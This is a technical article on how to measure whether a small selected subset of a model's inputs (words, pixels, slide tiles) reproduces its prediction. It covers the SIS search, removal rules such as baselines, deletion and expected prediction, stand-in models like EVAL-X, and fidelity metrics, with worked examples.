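# Fidelity of sufficient-subset explanations: measuring how well a few selected inputs reproduce a model's prediction

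## What a sufficient-subset explanation claims

A sufficient-subset explanation selects a few of the inputs to a machine-learning model, with the claim that these inputs alone are enough for the prediction. For example, if a classifier takes in a 200-word beer review and gives a probability of 0.92 that the reviewer liked the smell, the explanation might be five words from the review. If a classifier takes in 6,000 small image tiles, cut from one microscope slide of a lung tumor, and gives a probability of 0.92 for a particular subtype, the explanation might be eight of the tiles. Anyone who can run the model can check such a claim by removing all the other inputs and running it again. In the beer example, a new probability of 0.91 would mean the five words were enough, while 0.40 would mean they were not, even if they look relevant to a reader.

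Fidelity measures how well the selected inputs alone reproduce the model's prediction. These explanations are appealing partly because they can be tested and partly because they are small. A pathologist can look at eight tiles, but nobody is going to look carefully at 6,000. The explanations are also limited in scope. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) say explicitly in *What made you do this?* that their explanations only point to the information the model uses and are not meant to summarize what goes on inside it.

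### Sufficient and necessary

The *full-input prediction*, f(x), is the probability the model gives when it has the full input x. The *subset prediction*, f(x_S), is the probability it gives when only the subset S is available. Computing f(x_S) requires choosing how to handle the other inputs, which one can delete, replace with a fixed value or average over plausible values. A *selector* is any method that ranks the inputs or picks S, such as a search, an attention score or a trained network.

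S is *sufficient* when f(x_S) stays within a stated tolerance of f(x). Published definitions differ on the tolerance. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, require only that the predicted class stay the same. Carter and colleagues require the probability to reach a threshold. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTER*, a paper on evaluating explanations in pathology, require the same class and a difference of at most 0.05. Suppose a two-class model gives f(x) = 0.92 and the threshold is 0.85. A subset that gives 0.55 is sufficient only under Bassan and colleagues' definition. A subset that gives 0.99 keeps the class and clears the threshold, but it fails the *CHARTER* test because it differs from the original prediction by 0.07.

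*Necessity* runs the other way: remove S, keep the rest, and see how far the prediction moves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with supporting passages that human annotators marked, call this quantity comprehensiveness. They score both properties as drops in the probability of the predicted class:

- sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_S), where a value near zero is good;
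- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S), where a large value is good.

A subset can be sufficient without being necessary when the input contains the same evidence twice. For example, a review might open with "gorgeous aroma" and close with "smells wonderful", with either phrase enough for the model to make its prediction. The model gives the full review 0.92, the opening phrase alone 0.90, the closing phrase alone 0.89, and the review without both phrases 0.15. The opening phrase is sufficient because keeping only that phrase lowers the prediction by just 0.02. It is hardly necessary, because removing it leaves the closing phrase in place and lowers the prediction by no more than about 0.03. A reader who takes "these two words were enough" to mean "without these two words the model would have decided otherwise" has misread a correct explanation. If the model instead needs both phrases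 together, removing either one sharply lowers the prediction, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

None of this vocabulary is standard. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field's mathematical definitions and found papers that use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For example, *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) defines "sufficiency" as a difference in accuracy, using a model retrained on the extracts alone. Running the original model on the extract is a different experiment and can give a different result.

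### The Sufficient Input Subsets procedure

How does one find a small sufficient subset? Trying all of them is out of the question, since even 30 inputs have about a billion subsets. Carter and colleagues proposed a greedy search, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), that needs nothing from the model except its outputs. It goes like this:

1. Fix a threshold τ (tau) that f(x) reaches. This is the level at which the decision counts as made.
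2. Try removing each remaining input in turn. Remove for good the one whose loss leaves the prediction highest. Repeat until nothing remains, and keep a record of the order.
3. Start again from an empty input and put inputs back, beginning with the last one removed, until f(x_S) reaches τ. Those inputs are one sufficient subset.
4. Take that subset out of the original input. If the prediction on what remains still reaches τ, go back to step 2 with the remainder. Otherwise stop.

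The result is a collection of subsets with no inputs in common, each of which carries the decision by itself.

For example, suppose a toy model takes four words from a restaurant review, "delicious", "never", "disappoints" and "Tuesday", and outputs f, the probability that the review is positive. Here τ is 0.80, and f is 0.92 with all four words and 0.30 with none.

| Words still in | f | f after removing one more | Word removed |
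|---|---|---|---|
| delicious, never, disappoints, Tuesday | 0.92 | Tuesday 0.93, disappoints 0.86, delicious 0.84, never 0.70 | Tuesday |
| delicious, never, disappoints | 0.93 | disappoints 0.87, delicious 0.85, never 0.71 | disappoints |
| delicious, never | 0.87 | never 0.88, delicious 0.25 | never |
| delicious | 0.88 | delicious 0.30 | delicious |

The last word removed was "delicious", so it is added back first. The model's score with that word alone is 0.88, which is above the 0.80 threshold, so the first subset is complete with just that word.

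Without "delicious", the other three words give 0.84, which is still above the threshold, so the search runs again on them. It removes "Tuesday" first, since the other two words give 0.85. It removes "disappoints" next, because "never" alone gives 0.25 while "disappoints" alone gives 0.10, and it removes "never" last. The search then rebuilds the subset, starting with "never", whose 0.25 is below the threshold. Adding "disappoints" raises the prediction to 0.85, so the second subset is "never disappoints". The search stops there because the only word left, "Tuesday", gives 0.29.

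The order of removal has to be worked out on the input as it shrinks. A simpler method, applied to the same review, would remove each word once from the full text and rank the words by how far the prediction drops. "Never" would rank first, with a drop of 0.22, because removing it leaves "disappoints" without its negation. But "never" alone gives a prediction of only 0.25, so "delicious" has to be added to reach the threshold, and the resulting subset has twice as many words as needed.

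Several details of the procedure are easy to get wrong. It has to keep removing inputs until none remain, even after the prediction first drops below τ, because the prediction can rise to τ again. In Carter and colleagues' example of a handwritten 9, stopping at the first drop would have left a larger set of pixels than the complete sweep found, at practically the same probability (0.700 against 0.704). If the model already reaches τ with everything masked, the procedure returns no subset, which seems right, since nothing in the input is responsible for a default decision. The paper's pseudocode leaves the last subset found out of the collection it returns. That can't be what they meant, because according to Proposition 2, masking the whole collection brings the prediction below τ, which holds only if the last subset is included.

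The search guarantees that removing any single input from the subset it finds makes the prediction fall below τ, but not that the subset is the smallest possible. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest one is NP-complete for common neural networks when a fixed value replaces the missing inputs, and harder still under stricter notions of sufficiency. Even approximating the minimum size is intractable in the worst case.

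In practice, the greedy search finds short subsets. On beer reviews with a strongly positive prediction for aroma, their median length was 3.9% of the text. Carter and colleagues also ranked words with two popular attribution methods, integrated gradients and LIME, and added them in that order until they reached the same threshold. The median length was 7.7% for integrated gradients and 7.2% for LIME. The longest subsets from both methods exceeded 80% of the text, while the longest from the greedy search was 17.3%.

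The number of model runs grows quickly with the number of inputs. One sweep over four inputs takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 runs, while one over 6,000 tiles takes about 18 million. For large photographs, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reduces the computation by ranking pixels with gradients and removing many at each step. The resulting subsets are still sufficient but may be larger.

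Other selectors avoid the search or replace it:

- Top-k selection keeps the k inputs with the highest attention weights or attribution scores. DeYoung and colleagues set k for each dataset to the average length of the passages that humans had marked.
- A trained selector is a network, or an extra output of the model itself, that learns to mark a small sufficient subset.
- Formal search looks for a subset with a proof that no allowed change to the other inputs can alter the predicted class.

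### Reproducing the model, predicting the label, convincing a person

Fidelity measures how well a subset reproduces the model's prediction. It does not measure whether the subset predicts the true label or looks right to a person, though people often confuse the three.

A model might wrongly give a slide from a patient without cancer a cancer score of 0.92, and a score of 0.91 when it is given only eight of the slide's tiles. Those eight tiles are a very good explanation of the wrong prediction, because someone who wants to know where the error came from can look at them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, because an explanation method should work on wrong predictions just as it does on right ones.

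Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgment of the explanation should be kept out of the test. They distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. (Faithfulness in this sense is a stricter requirement than fidelity, because two quite different computations can produce the same number.) They point out that a person cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since someone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, but every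 highlight would still misrepresent what the model relied on.

For image classifiers, the gap between plausibility and fidelity can be very large. Carter and colleagues (2020) kept 5% of the pixels in each image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and blanked out the rest. One of their networks classified 95.17% of the full test images correctly and 94.76% of the 5% versions, and its average confidence in its original answer rose slightly. On a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy dropped to chance. Four people who tried to classify a sample of the selected subsets got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people looking at whole images. The selected pixels therefore preserved the network's predictions and its accuracy, but looked close to noise to people.

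The same experiments show that a subset sufficient for one model may not be sufficient for another. One model scored 94.8% when given only the 5% of pixels chosen for it, but a separately trained network with the same architecture scored only 25.8% on the same subsets.

The inputs that people consider relevant may also be insufficient to reproduce a model's prediction. For some of the beer reviews, annotators had marked the sentences that describe the aroma. Carter and colleagues ran their model on those sentences alone and found that this often failed to preserve its decision. In *ERASER*, attention weights tended to agree better with human markings than other scores did, but to do worse on faithfulness. On movie reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with humans against 0.280 for LIME, while LIME had the better comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129. Their sufficiency scores were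 nearly equal, so this example shows a weakness of attention mainly on necessity.

Some papers report faithfulness, plausibility and task performance separately. *REFER* (2023) does this, then averages the three scores into one number. The separate scores are more useful, because high plausibility can offset poor faithfulness in the average.

### AUROC

For the question about the true label, medical studies usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every positive case above every negative one has an AUROC of 1.

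A model gives scores of 0.92 and 0.60 to two patients who have the disease, and 0.70 and 0.10 to two who don't. In three of the four pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient scores higher, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair scored 0.60 and 0.70. (A tie would count as half.) AUROC depends only on the true labels and the order of the scores, whereas fidelity is measured without labels and depends on the actual values, for example through the average absolute difference between f(x_S) and f(x).

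### Whole-slide images and multiple instance learning

Much of the recent measurement of fidelity comes from computational pathology, where the input is a whole-slide image, a scan of an entire glass slide of tissue that can contain billions of pixels. Software cuts the image into tiles, and a large pretrained network turns each tile into a list of numbers. Hospitals typically have one label for the whole slide, such as the tumor subtype, and none for the tiles. *Multiple instance learning* (MIL) trains a model on bags of items using only the label of each bag. Here, each slide is a bag and its tiles are the items.

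The model then has to combine thousands of tiles into one prediction. A simple way is to score every tile and average the scores, which is how *Decoding Future Risk* (2026), a study of precancerous polyps, calculated its slide probabilities. Most current MIL models instead learn a weight for each tile (attention) or pass all the tiles through a transformer, so that one tile's contribution can depend on the others. Because bags vary in size anyway, such a model can also run on a bag of eight tiles, which makes the basic check easy.

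The eight tiles in the opening example are close to a real result. *ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) trained a selector on lung cancer slides with about 6,000 tiles each. On average, the 8.2 top-ranked tiles, roughly 0.14% of the slide, were enough to bring the model to a probability of 0.90. But this is the probability of the *true* class, so the figure mixes whether the tiles support the correct label with whether they reproduce the model's prediction. If the full slide gives the true class 0.99 and eight tiles give it 0.90, the tiles pass with a gap of 0.09. If the model gets the slide wrong and gives the true class 0.20, eight tiles that give it 0.90 also pass, even though they contradict the model's prediction.

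The number of tiles needed can also vary widely around an average of eight. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) illustrates its selection method on two slides of the same lung cancer subtype, squamous cell carcinoma. A single tile takes the model past 90% confidence on one slide, while the other slide needs 103. The paper does not claim that either set would be sufficient for a clinical diagnosis. It shows the tiles in their place on the slide, after informal feedback from pathologists that they don't review cases by looking at isolated patches.

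## Running the model on the subset alone

Most models can't take a partial input. A network trained on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels needs values at all 1,024 positions, and a model trained on rows of hospital measurements needs a value in every column. Running the model on the selected inputs alone therefore requires choosing a *removal rule*, which determines what the model receives in place of the unselected inputs. The same subset can pass a fidelity test under one rule and fail under another.

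Suppose a toy model estimates the probability of an infection from two yes-or-no findings, fever and a raised white-cell count. It gives 0.92 to a patient with both, and 0.44 to a patient who has fever but a normal count. For a patient with both findings, an explanation lists fever alone as sufficient for the prediction. Whether fever alone reproduces the 0.92 depends on the value entered for the cell count.

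### Filling in a fixed value

The cheapest rule is to pick a baseline b, such as a row of zeros, a black image or the average of the training data, and copy its values into every unselected position:

f(x_S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

This takes one run of the model per subset, which matters for a greedy search that may need millions of runs.

In the toy example, a baseline of "no" for the raised cell count lowers the probability by 0.48, to 0.44, and changes the predicted class, so fever alone looks far from sufficient. But "no" means that the count is normal, so this baseline supplies information about the count instead of withholding it. Using the average isn't much better. If 30% of patients have a raised count, the average is 0.3, a value that no patient has and that never occurred in training.

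The general difficulty is called the *out-of-distribution problem*. Training shapes a model's output on inputs that resemble the training data, but a blanked input may not resemble that data. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a model's output on such inputs is unpredictable. If blacking out 95% of a photograph's pixels lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.40, the drop alone doesn't show whether the missing pixels carried the evidence or the large black area pushed the network toward another class.

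On paper one can separate the two effects. Write f̄(x_S) for the model's average output over realistic values of the missing inputs. Then

f(x) − f(x_S, b_rest) = [f(x) − f̄(x_S)] + [f̄(x_S) − f(x_S, b_rest)]

The first bracket is the effect of not knowing the missing inputs, and the second is the effect of the particular values that replaced them. Suppose 90% of patients with fever have a raised count. Then f̄ is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.872, and the drop of 0.48 splits into 0.048 from not knowing the count and 0.432, or nine tenths of the total, from entering "no".

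A fixed value can also make fidelity look too good. If a network classifies an all-black image as a ship with probability 0.90, then almost any few pixels of a ship photograph, on a black background, will seem to reproduce the prediction. Running the model on the fully blanked input reveals this problem and takes little compute, so that result should accompany any score based on a fixed value. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, add that fixed values make explanations easier to attack. For instance, a developer could build a model that detects blanked inputs and gives innocuous predictions on them.

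For text, the fixed value is often a special marker that means "word missing". Some language models are pretrained on text containing this marker, so it differs less from their training data than a black square does from an image classifier's. But the pretraining texts keep most of their words, while a sufficiency test may keep only five out of 200.

### Deleting tiles from a slide

Models that accept sets of any size need no filler. The subset prediction is simply the output on a smaller set:

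f(x_S) = f({x_i : i in S})

Running the model on the subset alone also takes one run, which is faster because the set is smaller. In pathology, Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues built a toolkit called HIPPO on this idea (*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, 2024). They object to covering tissue with gray boxes because the training data contains none, so the model may react to them erratically. A generative model could repaint the removed area, but nobody has shown that this works realistically on billion-pixel images. A bag with some tiles missing is still a valid input for a MIL model and contains no artificial patches.

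It may still be an unusual input. A model trained on slides with thousands of tiles has never processed a bag of eight, and deletion changes the proportions of what remains. Take the simplest kind of slide model, which averages the scores of the tiles. A slide has 100 tiles, of which 10 show tumor and score 0.90 while the other 90 score 0.10, so the slide's probability is 0.18. Now keep only the 10 tumor tiles:

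- Deleting the other 90 gives 0.90, which misses the full-input prediction by 0.72.
- Replacing them with blank tiles that score 0 gives 0.09, which misses it by 0.09.

This model's prediction depends partly on the share of the slide that is tumor, and deleting the unselected tiles removes that information. Blanking them gets closer to the original prediction, but only because a blank tile happens to score about the same as normal tissue.

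Models with attention have a similar problem, because the attention weights on a slide normally add up to one. If eight tiles hold 40% of the weight on the full slide, they hold all of it when the model runs on them alone, so each one counts 2.5 times as much. If the tiles holding the other 60% lowered the predicted probability, the eight tiles alone will produce a higher one than the full slide.

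Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used deletion to uncover errors in models that detect the spread of breast cancer to the lymph nodes. They trained the models on top of six pretrained tile encoders. Pathologists had outlined the tumor on every positive slide, so the researchers could delete each tile that touched it and check whether the model now classified the slide as negative. The best model built on the UNI encoder had classified the original test slides perfectly, but after the deletion it classified only 73% of the formerly positive slides as negative, and only 59% of those that had contained large metastases. For four of the other encoders, the overall figure was between 86% and 92%.

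Kaczmarzyk and colleagues conclude that the UNI model also relies on tissue outside the tumor. This is more likely than the alternative explanation, that deleting a large tumor pushes the output toward "positive" simply because so much tissue is missing from the bag. When they deleted increasingly wide margins around the tumor, the model returned more negatives. If missing tissue alone pushed the output toward "positive", it should have returned fewer.

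Removing the selected tiles tests necessity and usually leaves much of the slide in place. Keeping only 8 of 6,000 tiles gives the model an input much further from its training data. HIPPO can also add selected tiles to a slide that lacks them. This would keep the bag at an ordinary size, but the result would depend on the host slide, so it would be better to average over several hosts.

### Averaging over plausible values

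Averaging is also the natural way to withhold an input from a model that insists on having one. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, use a quantity called the *expected prediction*:

EP(x_S) = Σ_m Pr(m | x_S) · f(x_S, m)

Here m runs over all possible values of the missing inputs, and Pr(m | x_S) is the probability of those values given the selected inputs. The formula averages the model's outputs over every possible completion of the input, with each output weighted by the probability of its completion. This average is the f̄ from the earlier split.

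The condition "given x_S" matters a great deal. In the toy example, 30% of all patients have a raised cell count, but 90% of patients with fever do. Fever alone then gets three quite different scores:

| What goes in for the cell count | Subset prediction | Distance from 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Values drawn from all patients | 0.584 | 0.336 |
| Values drawn from patients with fever | 0.872 | 0.048 |

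The model, the patient and the subset are the same in every row, but with a tolerance of 0.05, fever is sufficient only in the last row. In the first row, it does not even preserve the predicted class.

The middle row corresponds to a common shortcut. According to Jethani and colleagues, LIME and another popular attribution method, SHAP, sample the missing inputs independently. This requires no knowledge of how the inputs relate to one another, but it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant patient aged 80, and the model is then run on out-of-distribution inputs again.

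Averaging the prediction over all plausible completions takes a lot of computation. With 30 missing yes-or-no inputs there are about a billion completions, and one also needs a good model of which are plausible. Wang and colleagues use *probabilistic circuits*, a family of models of the joint distribution of the inputs that allow exact sums of this kind. Combined with certain predictors, such as decision trees, they give the exact expected prediction efficiently. No such shortcut is available for a large neural network on photographs, so one has to sample completions from a generative model and average the predictions. The accuracy of the score is then limited by the quality of the generative model.

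A related quantity counts decisions instead of averaging probabilities. The *same-decision probability* is the share of plausible completions that get the same predicted class as the full input:

SDP(x_S) = Σ_m Pr(m | x_S) · [1 if the class of (x_S, m) equals the class of x, otherwise 0]

In the toy example the value is 0.90, because raising the count never changes the class. If a formal proof shows that no completion can change the class, the value is 1.

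Wang and colleagues prefer the expected prediction to the same-decision probability because the same-decision probability is NP-hard to compute exactly, even with naive Bayes, one of the simplest probabilistic models. It also ignores confidence, which a doctor would want to know. With a threshold of 0.5, a completion at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99.

They also prove that a high expected prediction guarantees a reasonably high same-decision probability. Let T be the decision threshold and U an upper limit on the model's output once the selected inputs are fixed, for a case that the model classifies as positive. Completions that keep the positive class contribute at most U to the average, and the rest contribute less than T. So EP can be no larger than SDP · U + (1 − SDP) · T, and rearranging gives

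SDP ≥ (EP − T) / (U − T)

For the patient with fever, T is 0.5 and U is 0.92, so the bound is 0.372 / 0.42, or about 0.89. The true value is 0.90.

The expected prediction also has a weakness, because an average can hide a wide spread. Suppose a model gives a patient 0.50, and almost all plausible completions of the selected inputs are split evenly between 0.99 and 0.01. The expected prediction is 0.50, a perfect match, although the selected inputs leave the prediction almost entirely open.

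An extension of the same-decision probability by Amoukou and Brunel, in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, catches this case. They wanted to cover models that output a number instead of a class, so they ask how probable it is that the squared distance from the original output y is at most t:

SDP_t(x_S) = Pr((Y − y)² ≤ t | x_S)

This measure also applies to a classifier's probability. With t = 0.0025, it is the share of completions that stay within 0.05 of the full-input prediction. That share is close to zero for the patient at 0.50 and 0.90 for the patient with fever. It seems closer to what most people mean by "enough" than either of the original quantities, because it accounts for confidence and errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

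Amoukou and Brunel also avoid having to model the distribution of the inputs. They fit a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to the data or to the predictions of the model they want to explain. To evaluate a subset, they send the case down each tree, following both branches wherever the tree splits on an unselected input. Training cases that reach the same leaves by the same procedure serve as the plausible completions, and the estimate is the weighted share of them whose outputs are close enough to y. The method works for continuous inputs, and they prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the data grow, under some continuity assumptions. With limited data, though, the result depends on which cases the forest groups together.

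### Looking up recorded cases

Another option is to find all the recorded cases that share the selected values and see what the model predicts for them. Every input is real, so this method doesn't require inventing a filler or a distribution.

Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, use such a test for models that predict how an ongoing process will end. Each case is a sequence of events, such as the steps in handling a traffic fine or treating a patient with sepsis. A set of events is sufficient if every case in the dataset with the same values for those events gets the same predicted class. Yaacov et al. rank the events by importance, add them one at a time until the set is sufficient, and report the fraction of the sequence used. This requires a same-decision probability of exactly 1 among the matching cases. A looser test could report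 the share of matching cases that agree, or the average of their probabilities.

The test depends on having enough other cases that share the selected events. The traffic-fine log has 129,615 cases but only 200 distinct sequences, so almost any selection has plenty of matches. Another log has 577 cases and 576 distinct sequences. If a selection has no matches, the condition holds trivially, and an event can count as sufficient just because it is rare, even if it has no effect on the model's prediction.

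This makes one of their results hard to interpret. With a neural network as the predictor, their method, AC4PM, needed 15% of the sequence on the traffic fines and only 6% on the log of nearly unique cases. Across the datasets, explanations got shorter as the number of event types rose, with a rank correlation of about −0.71. Yaacov and colleagues suggest that predictions in complex processes depend on more specific patterns. That may well be right, but having fewer matches would also shorten the explanations. The dataset alone can't account for the 6% figure, because a ranking from LIME needed 83% of the sequence on the same log. However, having fewer matches would shorten explanations from a ranking that tends to put rare events first, but not from one that starts with common events. Reporting the number of matching cases alongside each explanation would help to settle this.

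Exact lookup is of little use for continuous inputs. Two patients rarely share the same blood values to the last decimal, and no two slides contain the same tile. One would have to use similar cases instead and justify a definition of "similar". Amoukou and Brunel use the forest to define similarity.

### Retraining on the subset

If the problem is that the original model never saw partial inputs, one can fit a new model f_S that uses only the inputs in a fixed subset S and take its output as the subset prediction. This requires no filler values for the missing inputs, so the inputs to f_S stay in distribution.

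This approach requires one training run per subset, and even 11 inputs have 2,048 subsets. Explanations add to the number of runs needed because they select different inputs for different cases. ROAR, a test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this by masking every case according to its own explanation and then training one new model on all the masked cases. Jethani and colleagues, in *Don't be fooled*, object that ROAR still needs a new model for every explanation method being compared, and that the new model can learn the label from the positions of the masked inputs, a form of leakage.

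A more basic objection to measuring fidelity by retraining is that the retrained model is a different model. Suppose a hospital's infection model uses only the white-cell count and ignores fever. An explanation that selects fever is wrong about this model. But a new model trained on fever alone would learn that fever goes with infection and might give the patient 0.85, close to the original 0.92, so the wrong explanation would score well. Retraining measures how much information about the label the subset carries, which the original model may not use.

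### Training one stand-in on random subsets

A cheaper relative of retraining is to train a single stand-in model that can handle any subset. EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, works like this:

1. For each training case, flip a fair coin for every input.
2. Where the coin comes up tails, replace the input with a marker that lies outside the range of real values, so that the network can tell "missing" from "zero".
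3. Train the network to predict the label from what is left.

Written as a formula, with r for the coin flips, m(x, r) for the masked input and q for the stand-in's probability, training maximizes

E_{x,y} E_r [ log q(y | m(x, r)) ]

The coin flips don't depend on the case, so the pattern of gaps carries no information about the label. The network's best possible output for each subset is therefore the true distribution of the label given the remaining inputs. After training, each further subset takes one run. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues trained stand-ins of this kind on a single graphics processor. Training took 17 minutes for heart recordings, 39 minutes for hospital discharge notes and 22 hours for photographs of the retina.

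The output of such a stand-in depends on what it was trained to predict. EVAL-X learns from the true labels, so it estimates what the selected inputs reveal about the patient. Like retraining, it therefore can't show whether the original model uses those inputs. If the infection model ignores fever, EVAL-X will still treat fever as evidence. To measure fidelity to a particular model, one can train the stand-in on that model's probabilities instead of the labels. The ideal stand-in then outputs the average of f(x) over all cases that share the selected values, which is the expected prediction. A real stand-in only approximates this average, and its error becomes part of the fidelity error.

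Jethani and colleagues made the most direct check of the size of that error. On three synthetic datasets with 11 inputs each, they trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets and compared these models with EVAL-X on the inputs that four trained selectors had picked. EVAL-X gave a lower AUROC in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.027. The two weakest selectors swap places on the first dataset, although the paper describes the trend among the selectors as unchanged. L2X scores 0.742 and INVASE 0.740 with EVAL-X, but with the separate models L2X scores 0.759 and INVASE 0.767. So even under good conditions, EVAL-X can't reliably rank selectors that are this close.

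The conditions were very good because there were only 11 inputs. Fair coin flips make all 2,048 subsets equally likely, so each appears about five times in a single pass through 10,000 training cases. With 6,000 tiles, coin flips would nearly always keep between 2,850 and 3,150. The stand-in would never train on just eight tiles, so a subset of eight would be another out-of-distribution input.

The remedy is to vary how many inputs the mask hides during training. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) uses this method because it compares ways of choosing features, which requires predictions from many different subsets. For each training example, Zhang and Bates draw a masking rate anywhere between 0 and 1 and hide each input with that probability. They also hide every input in 5% of cases and none in 15%. With 64 inputs, a mask that keeps exactly eight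 then occurs about once in 80 examples, compared with about twice in ten billion if each input were hidden with probability one half. They also give the network the mask as a second set of inputs, which is another way to distinguish a missing value from a real zero.

Even with every input available, Zhang and Bates' mask-trained classifier was less accurate than an ordinary network on some datasets. It got 56.8% of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, right, compared with 61.0% for the ordinary network. On Covertype, a table of forest measurements, it got 94.1% against 96.2%. The differences on six other datasets were less than one percentage point, and the mask-trained model was slightly ahead on three of those. For the image datasets, however, the masks covered groups of features inside a network already trained on whole images, so those results do not show how well a mask-trained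 model predicts when pixels are missing.

These accuracies are for complete inputs, which are the easiest case for a stand-in and the least relevant to fidelity. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and Bates also retrained a separate model for each subset their feature-selection methods chose, and the difference between the methods persisted. This supports their comparison of the methods but doesn't establish that the shared model and the separate ones give similar probabilities for the same image.

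The figures in *Don't be fooled* have the same limitation. Jethani and colleagues compared each stand-in with the original model on complete inputs and found almost identical AUROCs:

| Data | Original model | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL (heart recordings) | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| EyePACS (retina photographs) | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| MIMIC-IV (discharge notes) | 0.775 | 0.774 |

This comparison is fine as the sanity check it was meant to be, since it shows that random masking did not ruin the stand-in. But equal AUROCs do not mean equal probabilities. Suppose an original model gives four patients 0.92, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.10, and a stand-in gives them 0.46, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.05. The two models rank the patients alike and so have the same AUROC, but their probabilities differ by 0.29 on average. Anyone who uses a stand-in to measure fidelity should compare it with the original case by case on complete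 inputs. On small subsets, the original has no output to compare with, but a few separately retrained models, or averages over real completions, can serve as a check.

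## Turning the gap into a number

Running a model on the selected inputs of many cases produces a list of pairs, f(x) and f(x_S). To compare two selectors, one has to reduce each list to a score. The simplest is the *mean absolute error* (MAE):

MAE = (1/n) Σ |f(x_S) − f(x)|

Here n is the number of cases and f is the probability of the positive class. MAE is in units of probability, so an MAE of 0.064 means the subset prediction differs from the model's original prediction by 6.4 percentage points on average. An MAE of zero means the two predictions match exactly in every case. Overshooting and undershooting count equally, and an error of 0.05 counts the same at 0.50 as at 0.95.

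MAE can range from 0 to 1, but it reaches 1 only if every full-input prediction is 0 or 1. If those predictions are all close to 0.5, MAE can't go much above 0.5, however bad the subsets are.

The rest of this section uses these five cases:

| Case | Full input | Subset | Subset minus full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | +0.09 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | +0.04 |
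| 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 |

The absolute errors add up to 0.32, so the MAE is 0.064. Other measures in common use give very different figures for the same five pairs, because they answer different questions:

| Measure | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.064 | How far off is the subset prediction on average? |
| Mean signed gap, positive class | 0.004 | Do the subsets lower the predicted probabilities overall? |
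| Mean signed gap, predicted class | 0.028 | How much confidence does the model lose in its original answer? |
| Root mean squared error | 0.071 | How large are the errors if big ones count extra? |
| Total variation | 0.064 | How much probability moves from one class to another? |
| KL divergence | 0.014 | How much worse is the subset prediction as a forecast, if the full-input prediction is right? |
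| Class agreement | 4 of 5 | How often does the predicted class stay the same? |
| Same class and within 0.05 | 2 of 5 | How often is the subset prediction close enough? |

### Gaps with a sign

The mean signed gap for the positive class, f(x) − f(x_S), is only 0.004 because the errors cancel. It is the right measure for some purposes, such as estimating totals. If a hospital adds up the five probabilities to estimate how many of these patients will need a bed, it gets 2.56 from the full inputs and 2.54 from the subsets. But the mean signed gap is nearly useless for judging explanations of individual predictions, since errors of +0.40 and −0.40 also average to zero.

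The sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues measures the gap in the probability of whichever class the model originally predicted. In cases 4 and 5 the model predicted the negative class, so the score uses that class's probability, which falls from 0.70 to 0.66 in case 4 and from 0.92 to 0.90 in case 5. The five gaps are 0.07, −0.09, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02, with a mean of 0.028. PyHealth, a software library for machine learning in health care, implements this version and averages it over several subset sizes.

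Lower scores are better, and scores can be negative. A subset that makes the model *more* confident than the full input therefore scores better than one that reproduces the prediction exactly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates the metric in a common framework with other criteria and describes it as rewarding a high value of the model's score for the original class on the retained input.

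This affects some of the results in *ERASER*. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME has the best sufficiency of the four rankings at −0.154, while a random ranking of the words gets 0.005. The average absolute gap is always at least as large as the absolute value of the average gap, so LIME's subsets changed the model's probability by at least 0.154 on average, which is poor fidelity. The random ranking may have done even worse, with large errors that cancel, but we can't tell from the published averages.

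Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, set negative drops to zero and turn the scale around so that higher is better:

Suff = 1 − max(0, f(x) − f(x_S))

Here f is again the probability of the originally predicted class. In the five cases the drops become 0.07, 0, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02, and the average sufficiency is 0.954. Overshoots no longer cancel drops, but they now get a perfect score of 1, even in case 2, which has the second-largest error.

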